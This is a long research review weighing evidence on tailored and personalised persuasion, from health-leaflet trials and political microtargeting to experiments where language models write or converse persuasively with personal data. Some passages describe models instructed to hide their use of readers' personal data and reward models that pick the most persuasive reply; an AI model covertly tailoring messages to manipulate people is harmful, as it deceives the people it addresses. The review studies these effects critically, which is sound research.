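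The second experiment tested appeals to political values on 1,101 participants, split almost equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. It included matched, neutral and conflicting messages, so the researchers could measure the gain from matching and the loss from conflict against the same baseline. Appealing to the other side's values reduced persuasion by more than appealing to a person's own values increased it. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis for this experiment, but not for the first.

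When a conflicting message does more harm than a matched one does good, tailoring is worthwhile only if the sender usually picks the right message. Suppose a matched message does 1 point better than a neutral one, and a conflicting message does 3 points worse. A sender who picks the right message three times in four does no better on average than one who sends the neutral message, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Being right four times in five gains only 0.2 points on average.

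Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in a British study of climate messages, *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* They asked a nationally representative sample to choose between pairs of messages that varied in emotional tone, stated benefits and policies. They used the choices to train a model that predicted which messages each person in a new sample would like or dislike. Messages people were predicted to dislike lowered their support for climate protection more than messages they were predicted to like raised it.

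They also built a single message from the most popular options. It raised support for net zero policies from 42% in the control group to 52%, and did better than the individually fitted messages except among people who already favoured climate action. Individual fitting may therefore be more useful to campaigns against a policy than to campaigns for it.

A wrong guess about the reader does not always backfire. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that a model had tailored to incorrect attributes still persuaded people compared with a control group. A message aimed at the wrong age group may seem slightly off without threatening anything the reader cares about. A wrong guess is likely to reduce persuasion most where values are opposed, as they often are in politics.

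This helps explain the small gains in the health trials. A leaflet about quitting smoking or having a mammogram rarely conflicts with anyone's values, so a tailored version has little resistance to avoid. The gain could be larger where the usual message clashes with some people's values. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' 2022 review gives the example of conservatives receiving climate messages that stress liberal themes.

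### Why the better message is hard to predict

Tailoring requires the sender to predict which message will work better for a given recipient, and researchers have found this difficult even for whole audiences. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, collected meta-analyses of 30 choices that a writer might face, such as whether to tell a story or to mention opposing arguments, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median of the 30 average effects was r = 0.10, and 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included zero. So for almost every choice, the option that works better on average could plausibly work worse in a new study.

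One of the 30 choices was cultural tailoring, which fits an advertisement to a culture's values and so is closer to targeting than tailoring. Its average effect was 0.073, with a prediction interval from −0.22 to 0.36. The estimate comes from consumer advertising, so its similarity to the 0.074 that Noar and colleagues found for health leaflets may be partly a coincidence. Using strong arguments instead of weak ones had a larger average effect, 0.19, though its prediction interval also included zero.

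Researchers usually respond to such mixed results by looking for moderators, conditions that change the size or direction of an effect. Stories might work in print but not on video, or for women but not for men. O'Keefe and Hoeken checked whether specifying such conditions made the effects more predictable. With one moderator, 90 of 93 prediction intervals still included zero, and with two, 211 of 214 did. Stories in print, for example, had an average advantage of 0.055, but the prediction interval extended down to −0.127.

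Choosing the most favourable conditions helped only a little, and no condition reliably made a message both more effective and more predictable. When O'Keefe and Hoeken took the condition with the largest effect for each design choice, the average effect typically rose by 0.06, but the intervals were no narrower. Taking the condition with the narrowest interval instead reduced the typical width from 0.52 to 0.40, but the average effect was also smaller.

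One reason may be that the moderators were too crude. Reviewers can only code what papers report, such as the medium or the topic, and these may not capture what matters. According to an early theory, health messages that stress losses are better at encouraging people to get checked for a disease, while those that stress gains are better at encouraging prevention. In a later version, the better choice depends on how risky the behaviour seems to the person, which a reviewer can't tell from the topic. The evidence for the later version is also mixed. There was also too little data to test many possibilities. Only 15 of the 30 design choices had enough studies to examine one moderator, and only nine had enough to examine two together.

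Another reason is that most experiments use a single example of each type of message, so a test of stories against statistics compares one story with one set of statistics. If the story happens to be good, stories will seem more persuasive. The next experiment uses a different story and may get the opposite result, and differences in audience or medium won't explain why.

Tailoring can only exploit differences in what persuades people, and a wide prediction interval is not evidence of such differences. The effects could vary greatly between studies because some messages are better than others, even if the same messages worked best for every reader.

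### A simple model of the ceiling

A simple model shows how these differences limit tailoring. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies above.

Suppose a sender has K messages that are equally good on average. Each person responds to each message somewhat better or worse than average. These deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and a person's response to one message tells us nothing about their response to another. The sender predicts every deviation, and the correlation between the predictions and the real deviations is ρ. Each person then gets the message with the highest prediction. Compared with sending everyone the same message, the average gain is

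gain ≈ ρ × σ × m(K)

Here m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The formula comes from splitting each deviation into a part that the sender can predict and a part that it can't:

deviation = σ × (ρ × p + √(1 − ρ²) × e)

The prediction, p, and the unpredictable part, e, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest of K predictions raises the average p to m(K) but leaves the average e at 0, so the gain is ρ × σ × m(K).

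If σ is 3 points on a 100-point scale, the gains in points are as follows:

| Number of messages | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

With ten messages, improving the predictions from ρ = 0.2 to ρ = 0.8 increases the gain from 0.9 to 3.7 points. Even perfect knowledge of every person would raise it only to 4.6 points. Better data can raise ρ but do not change σ. If σ were 1 point instead of 3, every gain in the table would be a third as large.

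In this model, the most that tailoring could achieve with the same messages is the observed gain divided by ρ, so a small gain in a trial doesn't always mean a low ceiling. The health trials found a d of about 0.15. Perfect tailoring would raise that only to 0.17 if the questionnaires predicted people's responses very well (ρ = 0.9), but could raise it to 0.75 if they predicted poorly (ρ = 0.2). The trials can't show which case is true, because each person received one version and nobody knows how they would have responded to the others.

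Writing more messages also helps, but less each time. Going from ten messages to a hundred raises the gain by 63%, and going from a hundred to a thousand raises it by another 29%. These figures assume the new messages are as good as the old ones and really different from them. A hundred rewordings of one argument might help only as much as two or three different messages, because people who dislike the argument will probably dislike most of the rewordings.

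In the model, σ measures only how much people differ in which messages suit them. Some people are easier to persuade whatever the message, but that variation adds nothing to the gain from tailoring. σ depends on the messages as well as the people, since a sender could increase it by finding arguments that appeal strongly to some people and not to others.

Two of the model's assumptions favour tailoring. The first is that all messages work equally well on average, when in practice one is often better. With two messages, a σ of 3 and perfect prediction, the gain is 1.7 points if the messages are equally good on average. If one is 3 points better on average, the gain over sending it to everyone falls to 0.6, because fewer people would be better off with the other. The second assumption is that a matched message does as much good as a conflicting one does harm. If the harm is larger, a sender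 with imperfect predictions would often do better with a safe message.

### How much people differ

Estimating σ requires an experiment in which many people see different messages about the same issue. The best example, from politics, is *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023), which used video ads for two policies, an American citizenship bill and a universal basic income. In the first phase, over 23,000 people either watched one of many ads or received only basic information about the policy. The researchers trained a machine learning model on the results to predict which ad would work best for which people.

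In the second phase, over 5,000 new participants saw an ad chosen by the model, the ad that had worked best overall, or a random ad, while a control group again got only the basic information. MIT News reported in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that ads chosen using one characteristic, such as party affiliation, were up to 70% more effective than the best single ad. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers had already tested the best single ad on thousands of people. The result shows that people differed in which ad persuaded them, at least on some issues. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

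A 70% advantage can still be a small number of points. If the best single ad moved support by 3 points, for example, the targeted ads would move it by 5.1, a gain of 2.1. With ten equally good ads, σ in the model above would then be at least 1.4 points, and it would be 2.7 points if ρ were 0.5.

Using up to four characteristics, including age, ideology and moral values, worked no better than using one. Party affiliation may have already captured most of the differences that mattered, or there may have been other differences that age and moral values did not help predict. Only the first explanation would put the ceiling close to the gain that Tappin and colleagues found.

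In the experiments on motives, by contrast, messages matched to more characteristics outperformed messages matched to fewer, by an average r of 0.16. The results may differ because a writer who learns a second fact about someone can add a passage that addresses it, while Tappin and colleagues' model could only choose among finished ads. A second fact is useful to such a model only if it changes which ad the model chooses.

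Other political research suggests that people respond much more alike. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) cites a 2020 study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck that found little variation between people in their responses to political ads, which would leave little room for targeting. Jacobs-Harukawa's own experiment, during the 2020 US presidential election, was more favourable to targeting. It used five ads attacking Joe Biden and a model that predicted which would work best on each participant. Among people with no party allegiance who had not yet voted, targeting increased dislike of Biden by 8.7 points. This is a large effect, but it comes from one subgroup. The control group also saw randomly chosen ads, so some of the advantage could come from avoiding ads that were weak for everyone.

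These findings are compatible if σ depends heavily on the issue and the set of ads. Five attacks on one politician might all work in much the same way, whereas ads for a basic income can appeal to fairness, freedom or economic security, which voters value differently. But varied messages are not enough to make tailoring pay off. In the climate study by Sorace and colleagues, the messages combined many policies and framings, yet one combination worked well enough for most people that fitting messages to individuals did worse.

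The value of ρ also depends on how much the sender can learn from experience. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company advertising a product online can see who buys it and keep improving its choice of ads. A political campaign rarely finds out whether an ad changed someone's mind or vote, so it may predict badly even with plenty of data about each voter. A health service is in between, because it can check who came for a mammogram but usually has to ask people whether they have quit smoking.

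## What personalisation adds when a model writes the message

Tailoring programmes and political campaigns have had to choose among messages written in advance. A language model can write a new message for each person, using whatever facts are in its prompt (the instructions and information it is given). If the gain from tailoring has been small because message libraries were too limited or too crude, personalised AI messages should do clearly better than generic ones. Few researchers have made that comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages.

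### The early conflict

The first encouraging results came from advertising. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total. The researchers asked ChatGPT, or the earlier model GPT-3, for messages that suited a particular personality trait or set of values. The prompts were short, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants compared or rated the messages and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 favoured the matching message and 20 were statistically significant. Telling people that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities made no detectable difference.

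Most of these tests compare messages written for different kinds of people, such as an ad for extraverts and an ad for introverts. An introvert who prefers the quieter ad may simply dislike the loud one. In Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' review, too, matching looked most effective when compared with a message that conflicted with people's motives.

Only the last experiment included generic ads. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both fitted to the person's most pronounced trait. People whose first Rome ad was personalised rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and were willing to spend $117 more on the trip. These differences correspond to d values of about 0.31 and 0.24. Both are larger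 than the 0.15 found in the health trials, but they concern opinions of an ad and a hypothetical price. When the researchers compared each person's responses to both versions, the differences shrank to 0.24 points and $58. For the sneakers, personalisation made no significant difference on either measure.

A few months later, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts published *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, a much larger experiment on political messages. They asked 8,587 Americans for seven demographic facts about themselves, such as age, religion and occupation, and three political ones, such as party. GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words for one of four policy positions. Its prompt contained between one and nine correct facts about the reader, the same number of incorrect ones, or no personal data. A control group read no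 message.

| Issue | Generic message | Correct personal data | Incorrect personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The figures are rises in support compared with the control group, in percentage points. On average, the personalised messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points, which is consistent with a small gain but not a large one. The generic message did significantly better on China and NATO. Each additional fact in the prompt changed the effect by 0.13 points on average, which was not distinguishable from zero.

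Hackenburg and Margetts suggested three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone, in which case no amount of personal data would help much. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or its training may have reduced each group to one typical opinion, so that a message for a Democrat addressed a stereotype. In the earlier model of the ceiling, the first explanation means a low σ, and the other two mean a low ρ.

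The NATO results fit the explanations about poor prediction better than the idea that readers all respond alike. Correct personal data gave a rise of 5.62 points and incorrect data only 0.96, so people did respond to the fit of the message. GPT-4 did better still when it had no personal data and made the general case. On digital privacy, however, correct and incorrect data had practically the same effect.

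Teeny and Matz objected in a published letter that the experiment had used "simple sociodemographics", whereas their own work used psychological characteristics, so a null result was to be expected. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) argued in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data about voters but rarely have personality scores. They also pointed out that several studies cited against them had not measured attitude change. In one of these, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated real Facebook ads, and the match between an ad and the reader's openness to experience predicted how persuasive the reader found it. But both sides agreed that a null result from one model and one style of prompt did not rule out personalised persuasion by AI.

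### The figure of 81.2%

A third experiment seemed to settle the dispute in favour of personalisation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person's opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The outcome was how far people agreed with their opponent's side after the debate, taking into account their earlier views.

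| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human opponent without personal data |
|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |

The last figure became well known, but it does not measure the gain from personalisation alone. It compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effects of replacing the human and adding the data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) confuses these effects. It cites 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and describes the benefit of personalisation as a matter of consensus. Its experiment therefore personalised every persuasive text, so it could not test whether personalisation helped.

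The gain from personalisation is the ratio between the last two rows:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

GPT-4 therefore had about 49% higher odds of persuading people when it had their personal data than when it didn't. This is a d of about 0.22, using the same conversion as for the health trials. Salvi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison, which implies a confidence interval from roughly 2% to 117%. The true gain could be close to zero or more than twice the estimate, mainly because each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates.

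The debate format may also matter. Participants had to argue for a side the researchers assigned them, and in most conditions they ended up agreeing more with that side. The only exception was when they debated GPT-4 with access to personal data. With that data, GPT-4 may have been better at stopping people from talking themselves into their assigned position, which is a different task from persuading someone who is only reading or listening.

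### The largest test

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the gain far more precisely. Their three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model and then rated the statements again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position using one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Participants could stop after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

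The researchers tried three ways of personalising these conversations. The simplest was to include in the prompt each participant's attitude score and their explanation, in their own words, of why they held that view, both collected before the conversation. If someone opposed a higher fuel tax because they lived miles from a bus stop, for example, the model could begin with rural transport and skip air pollution.

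The other two methods used post-training, which is further training to make a model behave in a chosen way. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the personalised version, the training data also included the participants' attitudes and explanations, along with nine demographic and political facts such as age, ideology and party, so the model could learn which approaches had worked with which kinds of people.

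The third method added a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. The personalised reward model used all the information about the participant, both during training and when choosing replies.

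This last method works much like the simple model of the ceiling, with K equal to 12 or 20. But the drafts all came from the same model with the same prompt, so they were probably more alike than K separate messages would be. Hackenburg and colleagues note that using different prompts would have given the reward model more varied replies to choose from.

Across all methods and experiments, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The gain was similar for each method and never exceeded 1 point. The interval excludes zero and is narrow, so this is good evidence that personalisation helped, but very little on average. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation made up less than a twentieth of the total effect.

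The gain also looks smaller than in the health trials. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points would be a d of about 0.02, while the health trials' d of 0.15 would be nearly 4 points. The comparison is loose, because the experiment measured opinions straight after a conversation and the health trials measured behaviour weeks or months later. But even the immediate gain was tiny, although the usual worry about such experiments is that measuring opinions straight away exaggerates effects.

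The type of data makes this result more informative than the null finding from 2024. A person's own explanation of their view is much closer to what a tailoring questionnaire collects than their age or occupation is, and it comes from an individual assessment, as Kreuter and colleagues' definition requires. The objection that researchers gave the model only crude demographics therefore does not apply here. The result is still limited to models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, the newest being GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3. The comparison conversations were also not fully generic, because every model could respond to what participants typed.

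### Smaller experiments on politics, money and advertising

A gain of 0.43 points is too small for most experiments to detect, so their null results contradict it less than they seem to. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, GPT-4 wrote messages to 1,862 Americans about immigration and to 1,819 about whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. For the customised messages, its prompt included the person's answers on about a dozen subjects, including religion, income, party and ideology. Customisation brought no clear benefit, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes another experiment in which tailoring a model's rhetoric to people's party identity brought no consistent benefit.

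Personalisation might have a larger or smaller effect when people have something to lose than when they are only asked for their opinion. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested this with real money. Participants received a bonus of ten US cents, which they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post, written either by GPT-4.5 or by a person. Some posts were generic, and others were written for one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. The researchers also showed people posts for a group unlike their own. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for instance, would see a post for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. Writing for a group is closer to targeting than to tailoring, although the researchers did ask each person which group they belonged to.

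In the first study, with 658 participants, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised less. In the second study, with 642 participants, each personalised post received 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a falsely personalised one. The gain over a generic post was about a quarter of a cent. Because all six charities competed for the same ten cents, the result doesn't show that personalising every appeal would increase total giving.

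It is doubtful that the AI's personalisation was responsible for the new result, because GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies. The human posts were new, and this time ordinary Americans had written the personalised ones for people like themselves, with a cash prize for the most successful. That might explain why personalisation worked better in the second study, but the benefit of personalising did not differ significantly between human and AI posts. When participants in the second study rated the persuasiveness of the AI's posts, the generic ones scored 4.94 out of 7, the personalised ones 4.93 and the falsely personalised ones 4.55. Correctly personalising the AI's posts therefore added nothing to their ratings, while falsely personalising them lowered the ratings by about 0.4 points. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found the same imbalance with political values.

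*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written ads with ads by human experts. In the first study, the ads were written for people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants chose the AI's ads 51.1% of the time and the human ones 48.9%, which was not a significant difference. The ads in the second study used general persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, instead of targeting personality, and the 800 participants preferred the AI's ads by 59.1% to 40.9%.

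Neither study compared a personalised ad with a generic one, so the results don't show that the AI did better without personalisation. The second study used new ads, combined text with pictures and recruited different participants, any of which could have widened the AI's lead. The first study suggests that a model can fit an ad to a personality trait about as well as a professional can. If so, the small gains in other experiments are probably not due to a lack of writing skill.

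Some forms of personalisation made messages worse. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, used Llama 2, a fairly small model from 2023, to write replies to abusive comments on Reddit. They tried 36 combinations of training and context. In some, the model received the user's ten previous posts, and in others a summary of twenty. Simply adding the preceding conversation and the user's history to the prompt improved people's ratings of the replies, but several other methods lowered them. The raters came from a crowdsourcing service, so their ratings don't show what the abusive users would have thought of the replies.

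Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which replies that a model had fitted to hateful posts made users' later posts more toxic, while a generic warning reduced hateful posting. The model did not draw on a profile of each post's author, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that personalisation can make behaviour worse.

### AI messages about health

Health would be the natural place to find out whether models tailor better than the older programmes did, but the trials so far have mostly asked whether AI messages work at all. The most detailed is Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. They recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never had a screening test for bowel cancer. Participants received one of four things at random:

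- a short story unrelated to screening
- a patient summary of the official recommendations, written by experts
- a single message from GPT-4.1
- a conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to use motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people state their own reasons to change

Everyone spent at least three minutes on the material. Before and after, they rated how likely they were to have each of two tests within a year, on a scale from 0 to 100.

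Compared with the unrelated story, the expert summary raised the intention to take a stool test by 7.5 points, and the two AI versions raised it by 12.9 and 13.8. For colonoscopy, a more invasive test, both AI versions did better than the story but not better than the expert summary. The conversation did not do significantly better than the single message, although people spent three minutes longer on it.

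The AI messages' advantage of about 6 points over expert material can't be credited to tailoring, because both AI versions used participants' age, gender and other demographics, and there was no generic AI message to compare them with. The AI also wrote in a simpler style and often appealed to family responsibility and the example of others, while the experts had summarised a set of recommendations. The Japanese mammography trial had the same problem, since only its tailored letters explained the value of early detection. When participants explained why the single AI message had convinced them, 34 mentioned motivation and reassurance, 19 said it felt personal or relevant, and 17 mentioned accurate information.

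Participants in the trial also rated the importance of 13 possible reasons for putting off screening, and none of the materials changed these ratings compared with the story. An older tailored letter would have tried to identify and remove each person's main obstacle. The AI versions seem to have raised intentions without doing so, perhaps by making the test feel more urgent or more normal.

Sehgal and colleagues summarise two trials of chatbots that encouraged vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. In one, a three-minute conversation did no better than reading a public health factsheet for three minutes. In the other, parents could use a chatbot for two weeks as part of a school programme. Their children were three times as likely to get the vaccine or an appointment for it as children whose parents received no intervention. Leaflets showed a similar pattern, with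 a large effect compared with nothing and little or none compared with a decent generic message. But the two chatbot trials also differed in length, setting and outcome, so the comparison group may not fully explain the difference in results.

The school programme comes closest to measuring completed behaviour, though its outcome counts appointments as well as vaccinations. The screening trial measured intentions, and Sehgal and colleagues say the effect on completed tests is unknown. Some of the people who raised their rating by 13 points will never send in a sample. None of these trials tested whether a personalised AI message gets more people screened or vaccinated than a generic one from the same model.

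One of the experiments by Matz and colleagues comes closest to testing matching directly. ChatGPT wrote two messages encouraging exercise, one for people who focus on achieving good outcomes and one for people who focus on avoiding bad ones. Among 192 participants, the preference for the matching message was small and not statistically significant (β = 0.12, confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27). β is the change in preference, in standard deviations, when a person's focus shifts by one standard deviation. Each message was tailored to one of the two groups, so even this experiment had no generic message for comparison.

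### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found an ad, and personalised ads tend to do well on that measure. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that perceived and actual persuasiveness often go together, but that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. In one of Matz and colleagues' own experiments, 320 people each saw a single iPhone ad and a single political speech. They rated matching messages as more effective for both, but were not willing to pay or donate significantly more.

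The same gap appears in conversations. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which chatbots with different emotional language and apparent personalities asked for charitable donations. These differences affected how much people trusted the chatbot but had no consistent effect on what they gave. Ratings can also miss an effect on behaviour. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, personalised posts attracted more money than generic ones, even though participants did not rate the AI's personalised posts as more persuasive.

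The generic message also varied in quality. Matz and colleagues generated their generic ads from prompts as basic as "Write a short ad for a Nike Sneaker", with no instruction to persuade. For the generic political messages in 2024, GPT-4 was instructed to act as an expert in political persuasion and to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect. A personalised message is much more likely to beat a generic ad of the first kind than one of these political messages. Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment with a still weaker comparison. Personalised conversations with a chatbot led to larger donations than conversations without personalisation, but the latter were on an unrelated topic, so the difference includes the whole effect of asking for money.

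Tests on simulated participants can also mislead. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a test of chatbots that encouraged environmentally friendly behaviour. When language models played the users, personalised chatbots seemed to have a large advantage. With real people, they produced no significant change in behaviour compared with the non-personalised versions. The model that writes a message for a certain kind of person may share a stereotype with the model that imitates that person, which would make the message work well on the imitation.

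Most of the remaining differences between results come from comparisons between humans and AI. The 81.2% figure from the debates and the close contest between personality-based ads both depend partly on the skill of the human debaters or writers. The experiments that measured changes in political attitudes are easier to reconcile without these comparisons. The 0.43-point gain is within the range that the 2024 experiment could not rule out, and it is too small for the study of immigration and teaching to detect. The debates gave a higher estimate, but its interval starts just above zero.

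Field experiments would be a better guide to ordinary use, but they have not yet isolated the effect of personalisation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave a chatbot notes on participants' preferences, taken from the AI services they already used, but did so in every group.

### How much the models tailored

The second premise was that a model personalising a message does the same kind of thing as a tailoring programme. Both bring small gains on average, but the model's messages may have been less tailored than Jane Doe's letter.

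In both studies where GPT-4 wrote one-off political messages, the researchers instructed it not to mention the reader's characteristics, so that the personalisation would go unnoticed. This makes sense for a campaign that wants to hide what it knows. But it ruled out two of Hawkins and colleagues' three strategies, giving feedback and openly signalling that the message is for the reader, so the model could only adapt the content.

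The content does not seem to have changed much either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* used a model to reduce each message to one sentence stating its main argument, and found that the arguments in the customised and generic messages largely overlapped, although their presentation differed. This reassured the researchers, because it meant that neither version had better arguments. But it is a drawback in a test of tailoring, because a smoker who worries about gaining weight needs a passage about weight, not the general case for quitting in a different tone.

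Readers also noticed little difference. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, people who received a message based on correct facts about them were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who received a generic one to say that it would persuade someone somewhat similar to them. They were also 3 points more likely to think that an AI had written it. Matz and colleagues used a single personality trait because ChatGPT, when given several at once, wrote a sentence for each in turn instead of combining them into a portrait of one person.

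The debates are a partial exception. Salvi and colleagues found that the language of GPT-4's arguments was very similar in analytical thinking, emotional tone and other features whether or not the model had personal data. If the data did help GPT-4 persuade, they probably did so through its choice of arguments, which measures of style would not detect.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* makes the theoretical point that a sender with personal data can always send the generic message instead, so the data could never make persuasion worse if used perfectly. When GPT-4 did worse on China and NATO with correct facts about the reader, it probably used them badly, perhaps because its prompt told it to choose arguments to suit the reader's characteristics even where the general case was stronger. A better system would depart from the best generic message only when it had good reason to expect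 an improvement.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are therefore the fairest test of the premise. Their models received people's own reasons for their views, and one version could also learn from tens of thousands of earlier conversations which replies were likely to persuade which people. Most health programmes had less information than this, yet the gain from personalisation was still below 1 point.

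## What these experiments have not tested

The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments drew on a short survey and then about nine minutes of conversation. An assistant that someone uses every day can draw on months of conversation, and its developer can record which messages work on which people. Some of these advantages would only help a system choose better among the kinds of message already used in tailoring, while others would give it better kinds to choose from.

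### Tailoring within a conversation

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she keeps putting off bowel cancer screening because she can't take a morning off work. The chatbot can suggest a stool test that she can do at home, whether or not it had any information about her in advance. In an experiment on personalised chatbots, people in both groups get replies like this. The only difference is that one model starts with facts that the other has to pick up along the way. The experiment therefore measures the first of these two parts and misses the second:

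gain from tailoring = gain from data supplied beforehand + gain from adapting during the conversation

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured the first part with an outcome closer to behaviour than a rating of opinion. Their trial had 2,302 participants in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. For half of these people, the model had their demographic details and answers to questions about themselves and their problem. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of this half said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the other half. This 4-point gain (interval 0.2 to 8 points) is equivalent to a d of about 0.12, close to the 0.15 from the health trials. The personalised model did not give more advice, so quantity doesn't explain the gain. But "following advice" was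 a loose measure, since 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

Measuring the second part would require a chatbot that converses without adapting. Researchers could show each participant the replies that a chatbot gave to someone else, although many of those replies would make no sense. The closest existing experiments compare a conversation with a single message. Conversations did no better than single messages in Sehgal and colleagues' screening trial or in the political experiments of *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, so the second part may be small in short exchanges. A longer conversation gives a model more to adapt to, but if it persuaded better, the reason could be the extra time and information.

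### Months of disclosures

A chatbot with memory can use details people mention in passing, which a tailoring questionnaire would miss unless its designers had thought to ask about them. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a project on remembering users' preferences, starts from the observation that people rarely describe themselves to a chatbot but reveal a good deal while getting help with emails or translations. For *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), participants donated at least six months of their chat histories, with a median of 364 sessions per person. The study recruited people who regularly discussed their everyday lives with a chatbot, so most users will have shorter records.

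How well a model can infer someone's traits from such text depends heavily on what the person was talking about. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a system that predicted personality from over 3 million job interview transcripts, with an average correlation of 0.37 between predicted and measured traits. It also cites simulations of 1,052 people, built from two-hour interviews, that reproduced their answers to other questions with a reported accuracy of 85%. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models did much worse on single questionnaire items. When judging whether someone is outgoing, two models scored −0.02 and −0.04 for agreement, about the same as guessing, probably because people don't always show this trait openly when they talk.

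A correlation of 0.37 would be of limited use to a persuader. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with how much better one message works on a person than another. If the errors in the inferred trait are random, it predicts the person's response with a correlation of only 0.37 × 0.3, or about 0.11. Even a perfectly measured trait would give only 0.3. The particular facts in a long chat history may be more useful than the traits inferred from it. A smoker who has asked three times about losing weight has already given the information that Jane Doe's questionnaire was used to collect, so a persuader could pick the right passage without a theory of personality.

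*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the most direct test of memory, and its results were mixed. In the study, 992 people talked with a model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had a summary of earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and no personal information for a third. People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the model or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

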